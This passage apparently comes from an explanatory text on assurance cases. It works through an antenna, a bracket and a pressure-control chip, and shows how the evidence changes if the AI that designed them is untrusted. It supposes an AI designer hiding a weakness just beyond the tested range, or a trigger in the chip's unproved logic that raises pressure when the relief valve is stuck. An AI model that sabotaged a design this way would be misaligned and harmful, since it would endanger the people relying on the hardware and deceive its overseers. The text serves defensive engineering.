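Five-sevenths of 1,400 is 1,000, so the conclusion follows. Most of the doubt is now visible in the first and third premises, and engineers can see that they need to review the loads, test in other directions, run a fatigue test and inspect later copies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that deductive steps may require such extra evidence.

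Small doubts about the premises of a case add up. If there are ten premises and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10 per cent. A hostile designer needs to defeat only one premise, and will presumably choose the weakest.

In later work on AI, including *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby favour relying as little as possible on AI components and guarding them with simpler ones. The same approach suits a design that an AI system produced. Here are short cases for three such designs:

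| | Antenna | Load-bearing bracket | Control chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | It gives the required gain in every stated direction for the whole mission | Every copy carries its service loads for its whole life | It keeps the pressure in a tank within safe limits |
| Main evidence | Chamber measurements at both frequencies on a mock-up of the satellite; vibration and vacuum tests | A second engineer's review of the loads; a copy loaded until it breaks; a fatigue test on a fresh copy; X-rays of later copies | A proof that the logic meets its specification; a check that the layout matches the logic; failure-free tests; a separate relief valve |
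| Remaining doubt | Damage during launch, or a change in what the mission needs | A load that nobody listed, or a flaw in one copy | A wrong specification, a faulty sensor or a bug in the proof checker |
| Changes if an AI designer is untrusted | Measure a wider range of frequencies and build the antenna from the team's own materials | Test in directions and for durations that the designer could not predict; add a second load path | Write the specification without the designer's help; treat its proof as a hostile file; assume that the chip may fail at the worst time |

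The antenna case changes least, because engineers can measure nearly everything that matters about a bent wire. They can also rebuild it from a drawing, which excludes anything hidden in the material. The bracket needs more work, since a designer who knows the standard tests could add a weakness that appears just beyond the range they cover. This would be harder if engineers continued some fatigue tests until the bracket broke, instead of stopping at four lifetimes.

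The chip case can change completely. Suppose its proof covers only part of the specification, and tests support a claim that it lets the pressure rise too far on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. If the two fail independently, the tank is in danger on at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 demands.

If the designer may have hidden a trigger in the unproved part, the engineers can no longer rely on the figure of 1 in 1,000. Only the valve is left as protection, so the risk rises to 1 in 100 whenever the chip misbehaves. The risk could be higher if the chip can read the valve's sensor, because the chip could then raise the pressure only when the valve is stuck.

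The engineers could add a second valve of a different make and keep both valves' sensors disconnected from the chip. If each valve fails independently 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000, which is still ten times the original figure. They could also extend the proof to the rest of the specification. If that is too difficult, a simpler chip that they can prove fully correct may be better, even if it controls pressure less efficiently.
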